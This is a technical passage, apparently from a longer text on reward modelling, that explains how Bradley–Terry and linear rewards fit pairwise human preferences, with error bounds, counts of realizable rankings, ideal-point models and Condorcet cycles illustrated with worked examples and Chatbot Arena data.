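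Suppose that in every compared pair, one answer was one point more accurate and one point less brief than the other, so the only difference in the data is (1, −1). If the more accurate answer won 8 times out of 10, the data determine only that θ₁ − θ₂ is 1.39. Weights of (1.39, 0), (0, −1.39) and (5, 3.61) fit equally well, but they imply that people are indifferent to brevity, dislike it and like it, respectively.

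The software still returns a pair of weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only move along the differences in the data, so it ends at (0.69, −0.69). For two equally accurate answers, these weights predict that the shorter one wins a third of the time. Nobody has compared such a pair, and the prediction comes entirely from the starting point. A ridge penalty also divides the effect equally between the two weights, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help determine the correct division.

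Fixing the problem requires comparing different pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. In this example, that would be two answers that differ only in brevity, or two where the more accurate one is also briefer.

### An error bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues make this precise. They assume that a single linear reward with weights θ* generated every choice through the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that the feature vectors have bounded length and that the length of θ* is at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ then satisfy

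‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C·√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant and λ is any small positive number. The left side uses an unusual definition of length. Apart from a small term for λ, the squared length of an error v is (1/n) Σ (v·z_i)², the mean squared error in the reward gaps of the pairs that annotators compared. An error in the weights that affects none of those gaps therefore has almost zero length. In the example above, the distance between (1.39, 0) and (5, 3.61) would be zero if λ were zero.

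The main term is proportional to √(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. The constant γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. It is 0.25 for a gap of 0, but only 0.0066 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. When one response almost always wins, the outcome gives little information about the size of the gap, so the number of comparisons the bound requires grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For a similar reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

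### Pessimistic estimates

A small average error on the compared pairs doesn't ensure a good choice among all candidates. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four candidates and true weights of (−1, 0.1). (A further feature, which is zero for all four, is left out here.)

| Candidate | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

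Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ once. Comparisons of a₁ with a₂ are informative only about θ₂, so the estimate of θ₁ depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃, which a₂ wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.27 even though it is worse. If a₂ wins, maximum likelihood makes θ₁ positive, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks a₁ or a₂, the two worst candidates. Its true reward is then at least 1 lower than if it had picked a₄. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, because further comparisons of a₁ with a₂ never correct the estimate of θ₁.

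A pessimistic estimate avoids this. It considers all the weight vectors within the error bound and scores each candidate by its lowest reward under any of them. The true weights are in this set with high probability, so a₁ scores at most −0.9 and a₂ at most −1, however the single comparison turned out. The score of a₃ is always 0 because its features are zero. The score of a₄ depends only on θ₂, which the data determine well, so it rises towards 0.1 as n grows. The policy therefore picks a₃ or a₄, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

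In general, the pessimistic policy does well if the data cover the features of the best responses, even if they cover other features poorly. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic policy's guarantee by more than a constant factor. However, the policy passes over good responses if their features are unusual.

This estimate is hard to compute for a neural network. The paper suggests that the penalty InstructGPT used for drifting from the original language model partly serves the same purpose. But this penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, while the uncertainty depends on which pairs annotators compared, so the penalty is a good substitute only if the compared responses resemble those the original model tends to write.

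Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. Sun and colleagues later proved a bound that goes to zero for neural networks on a fixed embedding, if the true reward is smooth and training gets close enough to the global minimum. This bound shrinks extremely slowly in high dimensions. For a twice-differentiable reward on 2,048 features, with no extra assumption about extreme probabilities, halving the main factor in the bound would take about 2^1,025 times as many comparisons. Real reward models learn from far less data, so the theorem probably doesn't account for whatever makes their task easier.

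### Many features and few comparisons

Fitting could take fewer comparisons if the weights are sparse, meaning that only k of the d weights are nonzero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the best achievable squared error, measured on the compared pairs as before, then falls from the order of d/n to the order of k·ln(d/k)/n. With 2,048 features of which 100 matter, k·ln(d/k) is about 302, so, ignoring constants, reaching the same error takes roughly a seventh as many comparisons.

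Trying every possible set of k features would take far too long, so the practical method is the ℓ1 penalty, which adds β(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) to the loss. The penalty grows at the same rate β as a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless changing it would reduce the original loss at a rate greater than β. In the three-row example, β = 0.06 changes the weights from (0.99, 0.71) to (0.24, 0). This removes brevity from the reward but also shrinks the weight on accuracy to about a quarter of its size.

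Yao and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 penalty achieves an error of order k·ln(d)/n, almost the best possible, if the relevant features aren't too strongly correlated with the others. Without that condition, the guaranteed rate is the square root of this, which is much slower. In both cases, β should shrink like 1/√n.

They then fitted a linear layer to the frozen 2,048-entry embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B, using two preference datasets. With β = 0.5/√n, accuracy was at least 3 percent higher than without a penalty. On the rm-static dataset, about 4.5 percent of the weights (roughly 92) were nonzero with 800 comparisons, and 7.5 percent (roughly 154) with 3,200. On SHP, the figures were 4.2 and 7.2 percent. When they trained the whole network and penalized only the last layer, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.9 percent, both for this model and for the much smaller Pythia-70M. That figure is the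 peak of a curve fitted to the accuracies at different values of β, so it may be slightly too high.

These gains show that a penalty helps when data are scarce, but they are weaker evidence that preferences are sparse. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, the data are probably separable, so almost any way of restraining the weights should beat none. The number of nonzero weights also grew with the amount of data, as expected when β shrinks, so it doesn't estimate how many features matter. A person choosing a phone may plausibly care about only a few of its attributes, but the entries of an embedding don't correspond to such attributes one by one.

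### Other loss functions

The logistic loss is one of several ways to turn comparisons into a reward. The Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces σ with the cumulative Gaussian curve, which gives the *probit* loss. Refitting the three-row example with the probit loss gives weights of about 0.62 and 0.44. These are on a different scale from the logistic weights, but the three predicted win rates are the same to two decimal places. The two losses differ mainly when the model is confident and wrong, because the logistic loss then grows in proportion to the reward gap, while the probit loss grows with its square. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore distort a probit fit more than a logistic one.

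The *hinge* loss, max(0, 1 − θ·z_i), ignores a pair once the winner is ahead by at least 1. In the example, it gives weights of (1, 1) and therefore gaps of 1, 1 and 0. These gaps correctly show which side had the majority in each row, including the tie, but an 8–2 split and a 6–4 split get the same gap. (A later section covers rules that use majorities on purpose.)

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tested several alternatives to the plain Bradley–Terry loss, including the hinge loss, on about 82,000 preference pairs. The plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently did best.

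Sun and colleagues argue instead that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. If so, it doesn't have to predict the probability of each choice, and a simpler method may be enough. They train an ordinary classifier on single responses, as Galatolo and Beloucif did, and use the predicted log-odds that a response wins as its reward. Any standard classifier can be used, including ones based on decision trees.

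Researchers compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data and five random seeds. Each run used one of three reward models on embeddings: a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network or a classifier built from decision trees. They tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as the labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

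The labels came from existing reward models, with simulated errors. In the noise experiments, the chance of a correct label was σ(βΔr), where Δr is the difference in the simulated annotator's reward and β sets the noise level. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards rescaled. Bradley–Terry therefore had the right link function in these experiments, and the classifiers seem to have done better because they learned better from limited, noisy data. We can't tell from this experiment how either method handles people who want different things.

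The dependence on noise may also explain Liu and colleagues' result. About 73 percent of their pairs came from the Magpie datasets, where each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, as scored by another reward model. Such labels should be unusually consistent, and Sun and colleagues also found Bradley–Terry to be better when labels were consistent.

The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two random responses to one prompt are often about equally good, so they are hard to label correctly. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, and training on such pairs gave better results, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But the simulated annotator could score any two responses on one scale, whereas a person may not be able to judge whether a poem is better than an answer to an unrelated tax question.

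When annotators give each response a numerical rating, the developer can fit the reward model to the ratings directly or to the differences between ratings for the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these two methods, using squared error for both. Taking differences removes anything that raises or lowers all the ratings for a prompt equally, such as a topic that annotators enjoy. With a linear reward, those effects can distort the weights if the developer fits the ratings directly. But if responses to the same prompt have similar features, the differences are small and the weights are harder to estimate from them, so neither method is always better for linear rewards.

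Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the rewards, so squaring a set of positive rewards doesn't change its result. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift also depends on the differences between rewards. Its ideal policy weights each response's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 2. With τ = 1, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are squared to 1 and 4, it becomes 20 times as likely.

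*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether the size of the true reward is meaningful if people reveal it only through comparisons. It proposes judging a reward model by how often it ranks a pair in the wrong order. Under Bradley–Terry, however, choice frequencies do determine the size of the reward gap between two responses. That inference depends on the assumption that the logistic curve describes how people choose.

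## Which rankings can a linear reward express?

A ranking is *realizable* if some function in the reward class produces it. The loss function affects which weights the developer ends up with, but some rankings are not realizable with any weights, so no fitting method or amount of data can produce them.

Three candidates and one feature are enough to produce rankings that a linear reward cannot express. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, place three candidates at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. These could be a short, a medium and a long answer, with length as the feature. A positive weight gives the order long, medium, short, and a negative weight reverses it. The other four of the six rankings are unrealizable, including both that put the medium answer first. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*,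 describe the same problem. If each item and each user is described by a single number, every user gets either the popularity ranking or its reverse.

### Half-spaces of weights

A linear reward ranks a above b when θ·(x(a) − x(b)) is positive. The weights θ can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The weights that give a and b equal rewards form a flat surface through the origin, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. We call it a plane for any number of features. Weights on one side of the plane rank a above b, and weights on the other side rank b above a.

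With n candidates there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and their planes cut the space of weights into regions. Two weight vectors agree on every pair, and so give the same ranking, exactly when they lie in the same region. The number of regions is therefore the number of realizable rankings.

The earlier answers A, B and C have features (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) for accuracy and brevity. If only accuracy counts, the ranking is A, B, C. B passes A once the weight on brevity exceeds half the weight on accuracy, C passes A once it exceeds the weight on accuracy, and C passes B once it exceeds twice that weight, which gives four rankings in total. The remaining two rankings put B last and require negative weights on both features. If a developer requires non-negative weights, as the heart transplant researchers did, the reward cannot express those two.

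The regions can differ greatly in size. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) defines a ranking's *stability* as the share of the allowed weights that produce it. One of its examples, CSMetrics, ranks computer science departments by measured and predicted citations, with one adjustable number setting their relative importance. Varying this number from 0 to 1 gives 336 rankings of the top 100 departments. Setting it to 0.3 gives a ranking with a stability of 0.3 percent, in which Cornell is 11th. The most stable ranking has a stability of 2 percent, and Cornell is 10th in it. When the weights of a fitted reward lie in a small region, an error well within the usual standard errors can change the ranking.

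### Counting the regions

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, asked in how many ways an art judge could rank n paintings by weighted averages of d attributes. Write Q(n, d) for this number. If the feature vectors are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain coincidences, then

Q(n, d) = Q(n−1, d) + (n−1)·Q(n−1, d−1)

Cover starts the recurrence from Q(n, 1) = 2 for n of at least 2, because one feature allows only an order and its reverse, and from Q(2, d) = 2, because two candidates have only two orders. Starting from Q(1, d) = 1 instead of Q(2, d) = 2 gives the same numbers. According to *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers* (Smith, 2014), Bennett had already published the recurrence without proof in 1956, in *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix*.

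The proof adds one candidate at a time. The nth candidate brings n−1 new planes, one for its tie with each earlier candidate. Each new plane has one dimension fewer than the whole space, and the old planes cut it into Q(n−1, d−1) pieces, each of which splits one old region in two. Where two new planes meet, the new candidate ties with two earlier ones, so those two also tie with each other and the intersection lies on an old plane. The new planes therefore never cross inside an old region, and each adds Q(n−1, d−1) regions.

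With two features, the total is n(n−1). For ten candidates, the recurrence gives these numbers:

| Features | Realizable rankings | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.048% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Smith proves that no arrangement of the candidates allows more rankings than general position, so these numbers are upper limits for any choice of features.

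Cover's definition of general position, which rules out three candidates on a line, four in a plane and so on, is slightly too weak, as an example below shows. *Application of arrangement theory to unfolding models* (Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige, 2010) gives a stricter condition: for any d pairs of candidates, the d feature differences must be linearly independent unless the lines joining the pairs form a closed loop. With two features, this means that no two of the lines joining candidates are parallel. Features that take only a few values, such as grades from 0 to 5, often violate this condition, and a linear reward can then express fewer rankings.

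For a fixed number of features, Q(n, d) grows in proportion to n^(2d−2), far slower than the total number of rankings, n!. Cover gives a way to calculate the share of rankings that are realizable. It equals the probability of getting at most d−1 tails from n−2 coins that land heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. Nearly all the coins will land tails, so the share stays tiny until d is almost as large as n. For 1,000 candidates, it takes about 993 features to make half the rankings realizable.

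These shares count all rankings equally, but nobody would hold most rankings of 1,000 responses. People tend to rank similar responses close together, and a reasonable description gives those responses similar features. The shares therefore show how restrictive the linear form is, but not how often it rules out a ranking that somebody holds.

Comparisons for language models also have a different structure. A typical dataset has one pair of responses for each of N prompts, and the weights only have to get the order right within each pair. The annotators' choices can form 2^N patterns. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) gives a formula that, applied to these pairs, limits the number of realizable patterns to

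2·[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N−1. If the feature differences have no special relationships, the number of realizable patterns equals this limit. All patterns are then realizable if N is at most d, which is why small datasets are so often separable. Exactly half are realizable if N is 2d, or 4,096 pairs for 2,048 features. On 5,000 pairs, fewer than one pattern in 10^37 is realizable.

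### One candidate too many

In the table, every ranking becomes realizable at nine features, one fewer than the number of candidates. The reason is that the weights then have to satisfy no more equations than there are unknowns. Choose any scores s₁, …, s_n for the candidates. Since adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing, the weights only have to satisfy

θ·(x_i − x₁) = s_i − s₁

for each of the other n−1 candidates. If the n−1 feature differences are linearly independent, which is possible only when n is at most d + 1, these equations have a solution for any scores. The developer can then choose the size of every reward gap as well as the order.

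Linear rewards cannot express every ranking of d + 2 candidates. Bennett proved that any d + 2 candidates divide into two groups such that no linear reward ranks all of either group above all of the other. The conditions Σ c_i = 0 and Σ c_i x_i = 0 give d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which the c_i are not all zero. One group contains the candidates with positive c_i, and the other contains the rest. Some weighted average of the feature vectors in one group then equals a weighted average of those in the other. A linear reward gives both averages the same value, so it cannot score every member of one group above every member of the other.

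With two features and four candidates, this can happen in two ways. If one candidate lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its features are a weighted average of theirs, so it can never come first or last. If the four form a quadrilateral, any of them can come first, but two opposite corners can never take the top two places. In general position, each arrangement allows 12 of the 24 rankings.

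Best-of-N selection uses only the top-ranked response, and a linear reward with many features does little to restrict which response that can be. A candidate can come first unless its features are a weighted average of the other candidates' features. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that random points in high dimensions are unlikely to be weighted averages of one another, even when the points greatly outnumber the dimensions. So with thousands of features, for any given response to a prompt, there are probably weights that rank it first. But the same weights apply to every prompt, so the developer can't choose the winners independently for a large number of prompts.

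### Features that should match

Suppose the candidates are four drafts of an email. The first feature is 1 if the greeting is formal and 0 if it is casual, and the second feature describes the sign-off in the same way. The drafts are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A reader who wants the greeting and sign-off to match prefers both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the other two.

A linear reward gives the drafts (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) the values 0, θ₂, θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂. Ranking (0, 0) above (0, 1) requires θ₂ < 0. Ranking (1, 1) above (1, 0) requires θ₁ + θ₂ > θ₁, so θ₂ > 0. No weights satisfy both. This reader likes a formal sign-off after a formal greeting and dislikes it after a casual one, but a linear reward adds the same θ₂ for it in both cases.

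The reader's preferences include four comparisons between a matching draft and a mismatched one. If neither weight is zero, a linear reward orders exactly two of the four pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing.

These four drafts are the corners of a square, and they allow only 8 rankings instead of 12. The square's opposite sides are parallel, so the six pairs of drafts produce only four different dividing lines in the space of weights. This happens even though no three corners lie on a line, which meets Cover's definition of general position. In each of the 8 rankings, opposite corners take first and last place. Moving the corners slightly would bring the number up to 12 but would not help the reader, because the diagonals would still cross and so opposite corners still couldn't take the top two places.

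Adding the product of the two features as a third feature lets a linear reward rank both matching drafts above both mismatched ones. The drafts become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the weights (−1, −1, 2) give them rewards of 0, −1, −1 and 0. A linear reward can now express all 24 rankings of the four drafts, because the differences between the first draft and the other three are linearly independent.

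Asudeh and colleagues use the same technique with a squared feature. For the short, medium and long answers, adding the square of the length gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Weights of (2, −1) then give rewards of 0, 1 and 0, so the medium answer ranks highest. In both examples the feature to add is obvious, but an embedding with 2,048 entries has about 2.1 million products of two different entries, and the developer usually doesn't know which matter.

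### A test for realizability

With many candidates, a contradiction like the one in the email example is hard to find by hand, but a computer can check for one. As before, let z_i be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's in comparison i. The test looks for weights with

θ·z_i ≥ 1 for every i

The number 1 is arbitrary, because any weights that rank every pair correctly can be scaled up until all the gaps are at least 1. Finding such weights is a *linear program*, a problem with linear constraints that standard software solves efficiently. To test a full ranking of n candidates, we only need to include the n−1 pairs of neighbours, since they determine the order of every other pair. Nasipuri and colleagues use a variant that keeps each weight between −1 and 1 and maximizes the smallest reward gap. The comparisons are realizable if and only if this maximum is positive.

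The test works on a large scale. A language model's last layer gives each vocabulary token a score that is linear in the hidden state, so the tokens act as the candidates and the hidden state as the weights. Finlayson and colleagues took a ranking of 100,352 tokens from the model Olmo 3 8B. They tested how much of it the instruction-tuned version's last layer could reproduce with 4,096 dimensions. That layer could put the first 2,480 tokens in the right order above all the others, but not the first 2,481. Each test took two to three minutes.

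When no weights exist, *Gordan's theorem* guarantees a simple proof of the fact. It states that exactly one of the following holds:

- Some weights θ make every θ·z_i positive.
- Some multipliers μ_i ≥ 0, not all zero, make Σ μ_i z_i = 0.

The two can't both hold, because multiplying the sum by θ would then make a positive number equal zero. The multipliers therefore certify that the comparisons are unrealizable, and anyone can check them by addition.

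In the email example, preferring (0, 0) to (0, 1) gives the difference (0, −1), and preferring (1, 1) to (1, 0) gives (0, 1). These cancel with a multiplier of 1 for each. After the developer adds the product feature, the differences are (0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which no longer cancel. The earlier phone-number case has an equally short certificate, since preferring A to B gives (1, −2) and preferring E to D gives (−1, 2), which also cancel with multipliers of 1.

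Nasipuri and colleagues interpret the multipliers as a flow along the comparisons, from loser to winner or the reverse. In the email example, the net flow has one sign at the two matching drafts and the opposite sign at the two mismatched ones, and the feature vectors of each pair sum to (1, 1). If the comparisons form a Condorcet cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), equal multipliers cancel for any features.

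A certificate never needs more than d + 1 comparisons. With two features, that is at most three, and a person can use them to work out what the description leaves out. With an embedding of 2,048 entries, a certificate may need 2,049 comparisons, which would be much harder to interpret.

The test is also too strict for raw judgements. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, their feature differences cancel, although we learn nothing about the features from this. It makes more sense to apply the test to one person's considered ranking or to a majority's preferences. If those fail the test, the developer can add features or, as Nasipuri and colleagues do, allow a small correction, or slack, to each candidate's reward.

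### Distance from an ideal point

A preference for answers of medium length is a preference for the right amount of something. The *ideal-point* reward represents such preferences directly:

r(c) = −‖x(c) − p‖²

The parameter p is a point in feature space, and candidates closer to it score higher. Psychologists call this the unfolding model, which Kamiya and colleagues trace to Clyde Coombs. Like the linear reward, it has d parameters.

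Candidate a ranks above b when p lies on a's side of the plane halfway between them. These planes don't have to pass through the origin, so they can cut the space into more regions than the planes of a linear reward can. With one feature, ten candidates have 45 midpoints, which divide the line into up to 46 intervals, each with its own ranking, compared with 2 rankings for a linear reward. In two dimensions, *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives a recurrence that yields up to 916 rankings, compared with 90. The recurrence has the same form as Cover's but starts from Q(n, 0) = 1, and the number of rankings grows like n^(2d) rather than n^(2d−2). It grows faster because every coordinate of p can affect the ranking, whereas a linear reward's ranking depends only on the direction of its weights.

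The two kinds of reward are closely related. Multiplying out the square gives

r(c) = 2p·x(c) − ‖x(c)‖² − ‖p‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is a linear reward with one extra feature, ‖x(c)‖², whose weight is always −1. An ideal point very far away ranks the candidates almost exactly as a linear reward would, so the 916 rankings include the 90 linear ones. Allowing a positive weight on the extra feature would let candidates farther from p score higher. This would give a second set of 916 rankings, which shares only the 90 linear rankings with the first. Together the two sets contain 2 × 916 − 90 = 1,742 rankings, the same number as a linear reward with three features.

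Even so, an ideal point can't represent the reader who wants the greeting and sign-off to match. Preferring (0, 0) to (0, 1) requires p's second coordinate to be below ½, and preferring (1, 1) to (1, 0) requires it to be above ½. A feature that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the term ‖x(c)‖² is linear in the features. On the square, the ideal-point reward therefore produces the same 8 rankings as the linear one. *Permutations of point sets in R^d* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) shows that special positions can sharply reduce the number of rankings, as when ten equally spaced candidates on a line have 18 under the ideal-point reward instead of 46.

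Having more possible rankings also makes it harder to learn which one is right. In the worst case, each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so it takes at least 7 comparisons to identify one ranking out of 90, 10 to identify one out of 916, and 22 to identify one out of all 3,628,800. Jamieson and Nowak prove that an algorithm can find an ideal-point ranking with slightly more than d log n comparisons on average, if it chooses each comparison based on the earlier answers and those answers contain no mistakes. An algorithm that picks pairs at random needs almost all n(n−1)/2 of them to be sure of the exact ranking.

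## Which preferences can no single score express?

Adding a product feature let a linear reward rank the matching email drafts first. No added feature can let a reward represent a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible for any three numbers. This is true whether the rewards come from a weighted sum or from a neural network of any size.

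### Order and probability

A score can match people's preferences in order or in probability. It matches the order if, in every pair, the candidate that most annotators prefer gets the higher score. If there are no ties, such a score exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one candidate beats all the others and can get the highest score, another beats all the remaining ones and can get the second highest, and so on.

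Matching the probabilities is harder. Write s(a, b) for the log-odds that an annotator prefers a to b. Bradley–Terry sets s(a, b) = r(a) − r(b), so the rewards cancel around any loop:

s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = 0

This condition is also sufficient. If it holds for every three candidates, the developer can give one candidate, C, a reward of 0 and every other candidate X a reward of s(X, C). The condition then guarantees that s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) for every other pair.

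Suppose each preference in a three-way cycle has a probability of 2/3. Each log-odds is ln 2, so the loop sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three candidates the same reward and predicts 1/2 for each pair, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Each candidate wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, which is half overall. Equal rewards predict the same overall win rate, so the gradient of the loss is zero.

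Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.7 for A over C. These preferences rank A first, B second and C third. But the odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, so Bradley–Terry implies 0.86 for A over C, not 0.7. The loop sum is 0.94, whereas a single score requires 0.

Changing the link function doesn't help. The Thurstone–Mosteller model also implies 0.86. Since B scores higher than C, the score gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B, so any increasing link function gives a probability of at least 0.8 that A is preferred to C. Fang and colleagues call this property *strong stochastic transitivity*. If the third probability were 0.82, Bradley–Terry would still be wrong, but some other link function would fit all three probabilities.

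A score that gets only the order of responses right is enough for best-of-N selection, but not for reinforcement learning, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

### Counting what a score leaves out

Each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs among n candidates can have any preference probability, but scoring the candidates provides only n−1 free numbers, because only differences between rewards affect the probabilities. For ten candidates, there are 45 probabilities and 9 free numbers.

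The other 36 dimensions describe cyclic structure. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) split any set of pairwise preferences into a part that comes from scores and a part that runs around loops. They work mainly with real-valued comparisons, but the same algebra applies to log-odds. Each candidate's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by n. In the example with a clear order, this gives A 0.74, B −0.33 and C −0.42. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves 0.31 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a third of the loop sum.

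Preferences can have a cyclic part and still give a consistent ranking. Singh and Davidov consider three candidates with score gaps of 1 between neighbours and add a cyclic part of size β. The ranking stays the same as long as β is below 2, but strong stochastic transitivity fails once β exceeds 1/2. Between these values, no link function can reproduce the probabilities from a single score per candidate.

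Only a small fraction of the possible patterns of majorities are also orders. If a coin toss decided the majority on each pair of ten candidates, the results would form an order about once in ten million tries. Real majorities are much less random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often cycles occur.

### Cyclic majorities from consistent annotators

A cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the candidates A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as in the cycle above. No single score can represent these pooled preferences, although a linear reward can represent each group's ranking perfectly if the candidates have two features and don't lie on a line.

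The three groups don't have to be equal in size. A cycle appears whenever each contains less than half of the annotators (*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). But consistent annotators can't produce arbitrarily strong cycles. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If each were 0.8, some annotators' own choices would have to form a cycle at least some of the time.

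Annotators with consistent rankings can also violate the loop-sum condition without their combined preferences forming a cycle. If 40 percent of annotators rank the candidates A > B > C, 30 percent A > C > B, 20 percent B > C > A and 10 percent C > A > B, then A is preferred to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.6 and A to C with probability 0.7.

Some kinds of disagreement among annotators never produce a cycle in the majority preference. Suppose an odd number of annotators each have an ideal-point reward with length as the only feature. Most of them then prefer the shorter of two answers exactly when the annotator with the median ideal length does, so the majority ranking is the same as that annotator's ranking.

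*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) studies a case with much more disagreement, where each annotator holds a random ranking and all rankings are equally likely. The probability of a cycle among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. With three annotators and three responses, it is only 5.6 percent, since 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle. Both results assume that no response is better than another on average, so they don't show how often cycles occur in real preferences.

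### Evidence for cycles in human judgements

In the classic experiment on individuals, from 1969, Amos Tversky offered students a series of gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Between adjacent gambles, some students chose the larger prize because the chances looked almost the same. Between the first and last gambles, they chose the better chance, which completed a cycle. Tversky had selected these students for this tendency in a preliminary test, so his results don't show how common it is. Singh and Davidov list several later experiments that report cycles, but note that researchers still dispute how common cycles are.

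True cycles are hard to identify partly because random choices can produce apparent ones. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.6, a single vote on each pair gives an apparent cycle 24 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. Taking the majority of 101 votes on each pair reduces the 24 percent to about 2 percent.

Most statistical tests of transitivity start from the assumption that preferences are transitive and can only find evidence against it. Finding none may just mean that there is too little data. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead starts from the assumption that transitivity fails, and checks whether the votes rule this out for every three candidates. This takes a lot of votes. With three candidates and a 60 percent majority on each pair, 100 votes per pair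 are not quite enough at the 5 percent level, but 110 are. With 55 percent majorities, more than 420 votes per pair are needed.

Most datasets for reward models compare each response only once, so they can't show how often people's preferences are cyclic. Detecting a cycle among three responses requires comparing every pair of them.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that public votes on three chatbots in the Chatbot Arena data violate even the weakest form of transitivity, although one chatbot in the dataset still beats all the others. With many chatbots and few votes on some pairs, chance could easily produce one such triple.

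Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots and found clear violations of the loop-sum condition. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other chatbots imply only 60.3 percent. In general, relative to unrelated pairs, the log-odds between two versions of one chatbot were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other chatbots from the same lab.

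One explanation is that a voter's errors in judging two chatbots aren't always independent, as Bradley–Terry assumes they are. Similar chatbots tend to share quirks, so the errors partly cancel and the better chatbot wins more consistently. Disagreement between voters could produce the same pattern, and we can't use the votes to tell the two explanations apart.

Correcting for these relationships hardly changed the leaderboard: the rank correlation with the original was 0.9999, and no two versions or sizes of a chatbot swapped places. A single score therefore ranks Arena chatbots well but gives the wrong odds between related ones. This may not carry over to reward models, which score individual responses to a given prompt. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.17 for two summaries from the same policy, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion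 of the data alone.

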